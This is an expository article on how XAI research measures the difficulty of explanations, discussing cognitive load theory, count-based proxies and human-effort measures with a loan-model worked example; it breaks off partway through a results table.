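# Measuring how hard explanations are for humans to understand: proxies and trade-offs

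## What makes an explanation hard to understand

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways of showing people why an AI model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Explanations take many forms, including sentences, sets of rules, graphs, heatmaps laid over photographs, and examples from the training data. An explanation is useful only if the person who receives it can follow it. Researchers would like to measure how hard an explanation is to follow without recruiting people every time. They therefore use proxies, which are quantities that are easy to compute or collect, such as the number of rules, and that stand in for the effort a reader would have to make.

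### One rejection, explained three ways

Suppose a lender uses a small model that adds up points from four inputs. Each $1,000 of income adds one point, each $1,000 of debt subtracts one, each credit-score point above 600 adds 0.2, and each year of employment adds two. An applicant needs 40 points for approval. One applicant scores 28, so the model rejects the application.

| Input | This applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points | Difference |
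|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | 40 | $50,000 | 50 | −10 |
| Debt | $20,000 | −20 | $15,000 | −15 | −5 |
| Credit score | 620 | 4 | 660 | 12 | −8 |
| Years employed | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | −6 |
| Total | | 28 | | 57 | −29 |

The lender could explain the rejection with a rule: "If income is below $45,000 and debt is above $15,000, reject." It could instead send a feature attribution, which scores each input's influence on the output. The last column of the table is a feature attribution, with scores relative to the average applicant: income −10, credit score −8, years employed −6, and debt −5. Or the lender could send a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed version of the input that would have received a different output: "With an income of $52,000, you would have been approved."

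A model this small hardly needs explaining, since anyone can read its point system, but it is a useful example because anyone can also check each explanation against it by arithmetic. All three explanations are correct for this applicant, but they require different work from the reader. The rule requires two comparisons. The attributions require interpreting four signed numbers and having some idea of who the average applicant is. The counterfactual requires reading only one number, but it leaves out the other three inputs.

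### Load on working memory

Cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed in the 1980s to improve teaching, aims to explain why some material is harder to take in than other material of the same length. In the version that Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) set out in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, new information first passes through working memory, which holds only a few items for a short time. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*, a work on algebra teaching, cites two estimates of working memory's capacity, Miller's of about seven units and Cowan's of about four. These limits barely apply to knowledge that a person has already organised in long-term memory. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory.

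The number of items a reader has to keep in mind depends on what the reader already knows. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, illustrate this with the string CIAFBINSA. Nine separate letters are more than most people can hold in working memory, but a reader who knows the American security agencies can recode them as CIA, FBI and NSA, and then has only three things to remember. Each of the three is a cognitive chunk, a group of items that a reader handles as one unit. Similarly, "debt-to-income ratio" is one chunk to a loan officer, while a first-time borrower has to keep track of two sums of money, a division, and some notion of what result would be worrying.

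Counting chunks misses how much the items depend on each other. Items that a reader can take one at a time load memory much less than items that must be considered together. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, call this dependence element interactivity. Learning the symbols of the periodic table takes a long time, but a student can memorise the symbol for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 is a short task, but by their count a novice must keep 15 interacting elements in mind at once. The theory therefore suggests that the four loan attributions may not be twice as hard as the two conditions of the rule, since the reader can look at each attribution alone but the conditions mean something only together. Nobody has tested this prediction by timing readers on this example.

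The theory also divides load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the content itself. The loan model weighs four inputs against each other, so a full explanation has to make the reader think about all four. Extraneous load comes from the presentation. If the lender labelled the inputs F1 to F4 and printed the key on another page, the content would be the same but harder to read. Better layout removes extraneous load without changing the content. According to Sweller and his co-authors, intrinsic load falls only when there is less to learn or the learner knows more. This is one reason readability and faithfulness can conflict.

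Sweller and colleagues conclude that measures of complexity that ignore what the reader knows are "largely useless". This should concern anyone who scores explanations by counting rules or words. The conclusion may be too harsh here, because they had students and lessons in mind, and a person glancing at a rejection letter is not trying to build lasting knowledge. A count could still rank explanations correctly for readers who know roughly the same things, but how well it measured difficulty would depend on those readers as much as on the explanations.

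### Effort, understanding and the feeling of understanding

When people call an explanation "hard", they may be referring to the effort it demands of a given reader, the effort the reader actually spends, the understanding that results, or the feeling of having understood. For studies of teaching, *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research* (Paas, van Merrienboer and Adam, 1994) separated the load a task imposes from the mental effort a person allocates to it, and both from performance. It assumed that the imposed load was the same for everyone, but given later work on prior knowledge, it makes more sense to treat demand as relative to the reader. The feeling of understanding should be treated separately from understanding itself because readers often misjudge how well they have understood.

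The effort an explanation requires differs from the effort a reader makes when the reader does not care or gives up. An applicant who has already found another lender may skim a ten-line explanation in five seconds, but this does not make the explanation any easier. Paas and colleagues add that frequent overload can reduce motivation, so past some point readers might put less effort into a harder explanation.

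Demand can also rise without reducing understanding, because people compensate by working harder. Their scores stay the same, so Paas and colleagues warn that test results alone can hide a growing load. Conversely, people can work hard without gaining understanding. An applicant could study the four attributions for an hour and never learn that approval requires 40 points, because the list does not contain that number.

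The feeling of understanding is the least dependable of the four. Low demand does not guarantee it. The loan counterfactual takes seconds to read, but the applicant may still not understand why $40,000 was too little. More effort does not reliably increase the feeling either. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that laypeople lowered their estimates of their own knowledge after having to explain how a device or a natural phenomenon works. They named the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same bias in a lending scenario, with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and feature attributions. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined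 their understanding.

People can underestimate or overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), 199 people used different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Interfaces that showed how the weighted attributes added up to a decision improved people's answers to quiz questions about the algorithm, but not their ratings of their own understanding. Interfaces that let people change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change improved both, but took more time. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found overconfidence among 455 people tested on heatmap explanations of an image classifier, with average accuracy of 51 percent and average confidence of 73 percent.

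Part of the reason may be what explanations leave out. In the user study of *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood what the easier explanations stated but did badly on what they left unspecified. A reader who does not notice a gap has no reason to feel puzzled. For example, someone who reads the loan rule, which mentions income and debt, could easily conclude that credit scores do not matter.

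### Faithfulness and simulatability

Credit scores do matter to the loan model. Keep this applicant's income, debt and years in work, raise the credit score to 750, and the total becomes 54 points, enough for approval. The rule still gives a rejection. Its defect is one of faithfulness, also called fidelity: how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes or how it behaves. Where an explanation yields predictions of its own, one simple measure is the share of cases in which it agrees with the model:

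faithfulness = (applicants on whom rule and model agree) ÷ (all applicants)

Agreement on outputs is a fairly weak requirement, since a rule could match every decision the model makes and still describe a different calculation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of such definitions, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) set a stronger requirement, that a faithful explanation captures the model's true decision-making process.

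Readability is how easily a given reader can follow an explanation, whether or not it is true of the model. Explanations that are easy to follow but false are a particular concern. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that such explanations lead users to build faulty mental models of a system and, as a result, to trust it without good reason.

Simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, draws on both qualities. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test for it called forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, regardless of whether that output is correct. The paper also describes counterfactual simulation, in which people see the output as well and must say what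 would have to change for the model to give a different one. A reader who has only the loan rule will predict the output correctly for the original applicant but not for the one with a credit score of 750. A reader who has only the counterfactual knows that an income of $52,000 is enough, but can only guess whether a credit score of 680 would also have been enough. It would, because it brings the total to exactly 40. A poor score on such a test can mean either that the reader didn't follow the explanation or that they correctly followed a false one.

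### Why researchers use proxies

An algorithm that is supposed to produce readable explanations needs a number to improve. Imagine software that searches through a hundred thousand candidate rule sets for the loan model. It cannot show each one to a person and wait. It can, however, look for the rule set E that makes this sum as small as possible:

error(E) + λ · size(E)

Here error(E) is the share of applicants on whom the rules disagree with the model, size(E) is the number of conditions in the rules, and λ is a weight the designer picks to set how much disagreement to accept in exchange for a shorter rule set. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that pushes the search towards some desired quality. This approach works only if size is the right thing to penalise. Lage and colleagues point out that the engineering is worth doing only if the regularisers serve the human purpose of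 explaining.

Cost is the other reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, from expensive and specific to cheap and general. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For the loan model, loan officers would handle actual applications, and the measure might be how many mistaken rejections they catch. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations or carry out the simulation tasks above. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal measure of interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. This involves no human participants, so it requires no recruitment, payment or ethics approval.

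Proxies were in use well before 2017. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, researchers commonly declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then presented an algorithm that optimised within that class. The three levels gave this practice a name and a set of conditions. They consider a functional measure most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, but they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They list sample experiments, such as showing that a new method gives sparser results than its rivals, on the assumption that someone has already run the human studies.

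Subhash and her co-authors define the complexity of an explanation as the cognitive effort users must exert to understand it, and explicitly prefer this definition to one based on size alone. But they acknowledge that the formulas in the literature measure various notions of size. They sensibly defend such formulas on the grounds that computed properties can pick out promising methods before anyone runs a user study. A rough proxy may be good enough for that purpose, but relying on it becomes a problem when no user study follows.

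### What a good proxy must do

A proxy must at least track readers' effort as measured by time, ratings or physiological recordings. If one explanation of a loan decision scores as harder than another, people should on average spend longer on it or report working harder. Matching the researcher's own sense of what looks simple does not meet this requirement.

A measure of clarity that works for one task may not work for another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a clear model with few features could better simulate its predictions but were less able to detect and correct its sizable mistakes, apparently because of information overload. A lender who tested clarity on the simulation task, and then relied on it to help staff catch errors, would have chosen the worse design. Difficulty also depends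 on the reader. A first-time borrower needs more effort to understand a rule about debt-to-income ratio than a loan officer does, even though the rule is the same length for both.

A proxy is tested most severely when explanations are optimised against it. Suppose the search above minimises the number of conditions and is allowed to define new terms. It may return the rule "Reject anyone whose applicant index is below 40." This rule has one condition and agrees with the model on every applicant, so both terms of the sum are as low as they can usefully go, but it is worthless to a reader who does not know how the lender computes the index. Counting conditions may have worked well enough while every condition mentioned income or debt, but it fails for this kind of rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a similar failure in medicine, where a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without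 considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. They offer it as a reason why people need explanations from AI systems. Readability scores can fail in the same way even if they correlate well with human effort across ordinary explanations, so the people in the validation study need to read the explanations that the optimiser produces.

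## Measuring the reader's effort directly

To check whether a count of conditions tracks effort, a researcher needs a measurement from the readers themselves. No instrument records effort itself. Each available measure picks up something that usually accompanies effort, but also responds to other things. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a review, sorts these measures into performance, self-ratings and physiological signals, and notes that the field has no universal standard.

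### Time and accuracy

Response time is the easiest measure to collect. Software records how long the reader takes to answer after an explanation appears, and researchers usually take a longer time to mean a harder explanation. If loan officers take 8 seconds to reach a decision with the rule on the screen and 14 seconds with the four attributions, the attributions may be harder to understand. But the times could also differ because some of the fast officers gave up on the rule or accepted the model's recommendation without reading any explanation, or because some of the slow officers were checking the attributions against the application, which the lender would want. Response time also includes the time officers spend reading the application and thinking about the decision, so times are comparable only if those parts of the task stay the same.

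Accuracy, the share of questions that readers answer correctly, helps to interpret fast answers. If fast readers do no better than chance, they probably guessed. If they do well, the explanation may be easy to understand, or they may have accepted the model's output without reading the explanation. A person who always does this will score 90 percent if the model is right 90 percent of the time, so experimenters need to include cases in which the model is wrong.

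### A second task

When an explanation gets harder, readers may keep their scores steady by working harder, and a secondary task is meant to detect that extra work. While reading the explanation, they also do something simple, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and the researcher records how quickly they respond and how many tones they miss. A more demanding explanation should leave less mental capacity for the tones. If officers respond in 0.4 seconds while reading the rule and 0.6 seconds while reading the attributions, the attributions presumably took up more capacity, even if the officers made equally good loan decisions with both.

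This inference fails if people neglect the explanation to do well on the tones. It can also fail if the two tasks don't compete. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes a widely used model in which people have several pools of mental resources, each with its own limit, divided partly by whether information is seen or heard. If that model is right, a listening task could miss much of the load that a heatmap imposes. A visual task would compete more directly, but it would also take the reader's eyes off the heatmap, changing the reading that the experiment is meant to measure.

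### Ratings of effort

Researchers can also ask people how much effort a task took. One of the most common questionnaires is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six questions. *GazeAgent* (2026), a study of eye-tracking glasses, used it to ask people how mentally demanding the activity was, how physically demanding it was, how hurried they felt, how successful they were, how hard they had to work for that result, and how stressed, irritated or discouraged they felt. Answers run from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and higher numbers mean more load, so on the question about success, 0 means a perfect performance and 100 means failure.

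Many studies report the plain average of the six answers, called the raw TLX. Suppose an officer who uses the attributions answers 70, 5, 20, 30, 60 and 25, in the order above:

raw TLX = (70 + 5 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 25) ÷ 6 = 35

With a clearer explanation, the officer's rating of mental demand falls from 70 to 55 and effort from 60 to 50. The average falls only to about 31, because the other four ratings do not change. Something similar may have happened in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants on explaining an optimisation algorithm. Explanations significantly lowered the ratings of mental demand and effort, but the raw TLX did not change significantly. For reading tasks it seems better to report the ratings separately, since some of them, such as physical demand, are barely relevant to reading.

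The Paas scale is a single question about how much mental effort a person invested, with nine possible answers from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The psychologist Fred Paas introduced it in a study of statistics training. Answering takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat the question after every explanation. Many studies shorten the scale to seven or five points.

Small changes in the wording of a rating question can affect the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students completed tasks of increasing difficulty with or without AI. The gap between the two groups' ratings changed significantly from task to task when they rated effort, but not when they rated difficulty. Students without AI rated a typing exercise at 2.46 for effort and their first real task at 2.90, which suggests that a rating means little without something to compare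 it to.

Ratings also mix an explanation's difficulty with its novelty. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) asked medical experts to classify research papers with several kinds of highlighting showing which words had influenced a model. The experts reported lower NASA-TLX load with coloured backgrounds than with bars or changes in brightness. But they also reported low frustration with no highlighting, which the study suggests was because they already knew the plain interface. An explanation that seems demanding in a one-hour study might be easy after a month of use.

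The timing of the question is also a problem. A rating at the end of a session cannot show which part of the explanation was difficult, and Attygalle, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) criticise such ratings for this reason in *Evaluating Real-Time Adaptive Interfaces through EEG-derived and Self-reported Mental Workload Indicators*. But asking for a rating at each decision adds a secondary task that can distract people from deciding, as Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*.

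### Three measures on the same explanations

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, measured mental effort ratings, accuracy and time together. The study recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged six chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, one without an explanation and the other five each with a different type of explanation of an image classifier. After each X-ray, the student rated the mental effort on a seven-point scale.

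| Explanation | What it showed | Median effort (1–7) | Correct | Average time | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 | 49% | 73 s | −0.34 |
| How | How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 s | −0.15 |
| How-To | A change to the input that would change the output | 5 | 65% | 50 s | −0.11 |
| What-Else | Similar X-rays with similar outputs | 4 | 68% | 60 s | −0.08 |
| Why-Not | Why the model did not give another output | 3 | 81% | 39 s | 0.23 |
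| Why | The area of the X-ray that mattered to the model | 2 | 87% | 35 s | 0.34 |

The measures agree about the extremes. Students rated the Why explanation easiest, and they answered fastest and most accurately with it. The measures disagree in the middle, where students rated What-Else as less effort than How-To but took ten seconds longer with it. Herm suggests that the students may not have been used to this kind of support. They may also have needed time to look through several pictures without finding any of them difficult. Across all answers, rated effort and time had a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. The correlation between effort and accuracy was much stronger, at −0.86, but it seems to have been calculated from averages at the seven points of the rating scale, and averaging usually makes a correlation stronger than it is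 among individual answers.

The last column combines the measures into a score called mental efficiency. In its original form, the score is:

efficiency = (z-performance − z-effort) ÷ √2

Each z is how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the average. Herm's version also includes time. A positive score means that people did better than expected for their effort. The score is convenient for ranking explanations, but it hides a difference that matters here. A reader who works hard and does well (both z-values at 1) gets zero, and so does a reader who gives up and does badly (both at −1).

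These numbers do not establish that a marked area is the best explanation of an X-ray. Each type of explanation came with its own pair of images, so an easy image could have made an explanation look good, although a physician checked that the images were equally difficult. A more serious concern is that students may have relied on the classifier, which was right about 96 percent of the time on its validation images. Students who went along with it would have shown the same low effort, short times and high accuracy, and Herm did not test whether they could catch its mistakes. Herm acknowledges that short times could mean over-reliance, especially with simple explanations such as Why.

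Accuracy in this study generally rose as reported effort fell, but the students who rated their effort "extremely low" did not have the best accuracy. Herm suggests this may be because there were few such answers, or because people tend to become careless when a task demands too little.

### Eyes, pupils and brain activity

Physiological recordings do not depend on self-reports, and they run continuously without interrupting anyone. An eye tracker records fixations, in which the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that long fixations indicate difficulty at that spot and many saccades indicate searching or re-reading. Many eye trackers also measure the pupil, which widens with mental effort. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive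 memories after experimental trauma* (2025), the pupils of 48 people widened as a mental-rotation game became harder. But pupils also react to emotional arousal and to light, so a bright heatmap could make them shrink even if it was hard to interpret.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When workload rises, slow theta waves over the front of the head tend to grow stronger and alpha waves further back tend to weaken. A common index therefore divides one by the other:

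workload index = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain, often in the prefrontal cortex, on the assumption that more active tissue needs more oxygen. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) describes studies that used it to tell high workload from low. None of these signals is specific to effort, since stress and fatigue can also affect them. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no single signal is sufficient.

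The recordings also capture the load of whatever the person is doing at the time, which may not be reading an explanation. Zhang and colleagues recorded EEG from 34 people identifying objects in noisy pictures, and measured their workload before any AI advice appeared. People relied too much on the AI when their workload was high, and heatmap explanations made no significant difference. The result is informative about difficult decisions, but it doesn't show how much effort the heatmaps required.

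A few recent studies have recorded gaze while people used explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose images of moles and melanomas, first with only an AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Explanations raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. Dermatologists also made more fixations with explanations, 16.7 per case instead of 14.2 when they agreed with the AI, and 22.7 instead of 19.6 when they disagreed. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations during disagreement as higher cognitive load, and suggest that explanations redirected this load without reducing it. That may be right, but an explanation also adds something to look at, which would raise the count even if reading it took no effort.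 The count also depends on the equipment. For cases of agreement without explanations, webcams recorded 8.2 fixations, while dedicated eye trackers, used with a different group of dermatologists, recorded 19.4.

A designer may want an explanation to make people look more. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, showed 56 medical students and doctors 24 chest X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card showing which part of the image to check. When the advice was wrong, these participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. A researcher who scored explanations by viewing time would have counted this checking against the card. Less looking can also be a problem. In *Communicating Uncertainty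 in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants with explanations looked more at the AI's advice and less at the shift plan itself. The study takes this to mean that they had less need to verify the plan by hand, but they may also have skipped a check they should have made.

Few studies of explanations collect both such signals and self-reports, so it is hard to say whether the two agree. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. They gave 11 expert and 10 student controllers an AI's solutions to conflicts between aircraft, with or without a heatmap of safe and unsafe routes. The EEG workload index was lower with the heatmap in both groups, but the effect was small. It accounted for about 1.6 percent of the total variation in the index, most of which was between controllers. The controllers said they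 were more willing to use the tool with the heatmap, but did not expect it to help their work more than the version without it. In interviews, experts warned that heatmaps could clutter the display and hide critical information. The controllers were not asked to rate their workload, so the study cannot show whether they also felt less load.

Studies of related tasks give mixed results. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes an EEG index that correlated strongly with controllers' own ratings in realistic air traffic simulations. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* tested labels telling readers that AI had helped write a news article. One-line labels increased fixation durations and saccades, but NASA-TLX scores and pupil size did not differ significantly. The eye movements may have reflected curiosity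 or suspicion about the label. They may also have reflected distraction, since *Quantification of Cognitive States via Eye Tracking* found that distracted people's fixation counts lay between those of overloaded and absorbed people.

### How the task changes the result

Readers' effort also depends on what the experiment asks them to do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested two styles of explanation on both an artificial task and a realistic one. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. Inductive explanations showed four plates the AI classed as similar and left people to work out the pattern. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and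 people could reason from these to a conclusion about the plate.

In the artificial task, forward simulation, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. In the realistic task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw both styles of explanation, one in each half of the session.

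| | Inductive (examples) | Deductive (ingredients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this style | 62% | 38% |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this style | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

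People who had to predict the AI liked and trusted the examples more, while people who had to judge the food liked and trusted the ingredient lists more. In the realistic task, preference was also a poor guide to performance. Accuracy was similar for both styles when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people gave the correct answer much more often with the examples, the style that most of them liked and trusted less. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the styles. Overall, explanations raised accuracy from 68 percent with recommendations alone to 74 percent. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

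Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Predicting an AI's decision from an explanation requires studying the explanation, so people in the artificial task had to make that effort and preferred the style that required less. People judging the food could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so when the ingredient lists seemed too demanding, which would account for the mistakes they missed. People may also have taken the more demanding style as a sign of a more competent AI.

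A third study unexpectedly supported this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the realistic task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, as in the artificial task. The researchers think that talking made participants attend to explanations they might otherwise have skipped. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use an interface, changes the effort it is meant to measure.

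The account is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Participants rated mental demand only in the artificial task, so nobody measured how much effort the ingredient lists required, or how much people put in, when judging the food. The two tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether participants knew the true fat content. The finding that preference did not predict performance is firmer, because it comes from the same people doing the same task.

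### What to validate a proxy against

Cau and Spano (2025) found a similar disagreement between measures in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, where 288 people decided on loan requests with different styles of explanation. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other styles, yet counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and reduced cognitive load when the AI was right. A proxy that matched ratings of understandability would have scored counterfactuals low, while one that matched load might have scored them high. Sanneman and colleagues cite studies in which AI explanations or transparency reduced workload, increased it, or had little effect. These studies used a variety of measures, which may be one reason their results differ.

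A claim that a proxy "tracks human effort" is therefore incomplete without the measure of effort and the task. Suppose a formula scores How-To explanations as harder than What-Else explanations. It would agree with Herm's effort ratings but not with Herm's response times. The measure and task also matter for the decision-set experiments of Lage and colleagues, which test the size of explanations against several measures at once, and for automated estimates of effort, which can be no better than the human data used to check them.

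The measure should match the explanation's intended use. If people must read an explanation quickly, the time they take on questions they answer correctly is a reasonable target. If it is meant to help loan officers catch a model's mistakes, the validation study should involve real decisions, include some wrong recommendations, and record how many of those the officers catch. A formula fitted to people's preferences in Buçinca and colleagues' realistic task would have selected the ingredient lists, but people shown those lists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong.

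## Counting the parts of an explanation

Researchers most often use counts as proxies. For a set of rules, they count the rules or the conditions. For a decision tree, they measure the depth, which is the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and an answer. For a linear model or a feature attribution, they count the nonzero weights. Counting is sensible because each part is one more thing to read and perhaps to remember. A decision tree with 5,000 nodes is clearly harder to follow than one with five. But as Lage and colleagues point out, a designer can't tell from this whether it is more urgent to cut the number of nodes or to shorten the average path.

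Two trees can match on one of these counts and differ on another. A balanced tree with eight possible answers has seven questions and a depth of three. A tree whose questions form a single chain also has seven questions and eight answers, but a depth of seven. Someone who wants to understand the whole tree has to read seven questions either way, but someone who only wants to know about one applicant might be better off with the deeper tree, if its first question settles most cases.

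Counts are also hard to compare between forms of explanation. The loan rule has two parts and the attribution has four, but calling the rule simpler for that reason assumes, without support from the counts, that a condition takes as much effort to understand as a signed score.

### Parts that matter little

A plain count gives a feature that barely affects the output as much weight as one that decides it. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed a measure called effective complexity that ignores features with little effect. Rank the features by the size of their attributions, hold the top k at their actual values, and let all the others vary as they do in the data. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which the output hardly changes:

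k* = smallest k such that E[loss(original output, output with only the top k features fixed)] < ε

E is the average over the values that the other features might take, and ε is the error that the designer will tolerate.

For the rejected loan applicant, let the loss be 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise, and let ε be 5 percent. The attributions rank income first, then credit score, years employed and debt. Fixing only income is not enough, because a person who earns $40,000 and is average in every other way gets 47 points and a loan. Fixing the credit score as well brings that person down to 39 points, but the threshold is 40, so the decision would still change for many people. With years employed also fixed, the applicant has 48 points before the model subtracts anything for debt, so only someone who owes $8,000 or less would get the loan. If 4 percent of applicants owe that little,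 the effective complexity is 3, and the lender could leave debt out of the explanation.

Effective complexity depends on the attribution method as well as the model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried three methods on a mathematical function with six inputs, two of which have no effect. Each method gave non-zero scores to the other four inputs, but the effective complexity was 3 for two of the methods and 4 for the third, which had ranked an important input below two minor ones. The differences were larger for a news item. All three methods gave non-zero scores to 25 words, but the effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. When the researchers kept only the top six words from the method with an effective complexity of 6 and replaced the rest with random words, the classifier still chose the same topic 76 percent of the time, about as often as with the longer lists.

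Six words are presumably quicker to read than 25, but the study did not show either list to anyone. Effective complexity measures how much the model can ignore, and a reader might need some of the words that it can ignore. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend their metrics to help choose a few explanations to test on people, not to replace the test.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measured complexity by how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions. They first convert each attribution a into a share p of the total, ignoring signs, and then compute the entropy H of the shares:

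pᵢ = |aᵢ| ÷ Σ|aⱼ|

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If one feature has all the attribution, H is 0. If d features share it equally, H takes its highest value, ln d. Imagine a loan applicant for whom income accounts for 0.7 of the attribution and the other three inputs for 0.1 each:

H = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × (0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94

Equal shares of 0.25 would give an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The attributions in the original example were −10, −8, −6 and −5, which give shares of about 0.34, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.17 and an entropy of 1.35. By this measure, that explanation is almost as complex as a list of four attributions can be. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. This number is 2.6 for the imagined applicant and 3.9 for the original one.

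Entropy probably gives some indication of how much a reader would lose by stopping after the first line. It is less clear that it measures the effort of reading the whole list, which has four lines in both cases. Entropy also has the weakness of ignoring signs. Attributions of +10, −8, +6 and −5 would also have an entropy of 1.35, but the reader would have to weigh reasons for approval against reasons for rejection.

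Combining simple explanations can also produce a complex one. Bhatt and colleagues describe two methods that each attribute an output to a single feature, but not the same one. Each explanation has an entropy of 0, while their average has an entropy of ln 2, the highest possible for two features. The researchers designed search procedures to find combined explanations with lower entropy but did not test whether people found the results easier to understand.

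### Experiments with imaginary aliens

A group led from Harvard University ran some of the most direct tests of whether such counts track effort. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage and colleagues a year later wrote explanations by hand so that they could change one property at a time. Each explanation was a decision set, a collection of if-then rules.

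Participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers told them that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. For some participants the system recommended meals, and for others it recommended medicines. Each question gave a set of rules for what suited a particular alien and a few observations, such as that it was the weekend and the alien was coughing. Participants had to rely on the rules because nobody knows what aliens eat and each question was about a different alien. A glossary sorted foods into categories such as grains and spices.

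Narayanan and colleagues used only a verification task, in which participants said whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a suitable recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, one observation changed, and participants said whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change too.

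The researchers varied the size of the explanation, from two to ten rules with either two or five terms in each conclusion. In separate experiments they introduced between one and five new concepts, such as "windy" for an alien that was checking the news or coughing. The rules either used the new name or spelled out its definition each time. The last two experiments varied how often the same condition appeared in different rules, up to five times.

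The two studies recruited 600 and 900 people, but analysed only the answers of those who passed a set of practice questions, 452 in the first study and 367 in the second. The table shows the estimated effect of each change. In each cell, the first number is for recipes and the second is for medicines. Times are for correct answers only.

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 | Rated difficulty, 2019 (1–5) |
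|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 | +0.05 / +0.05 |
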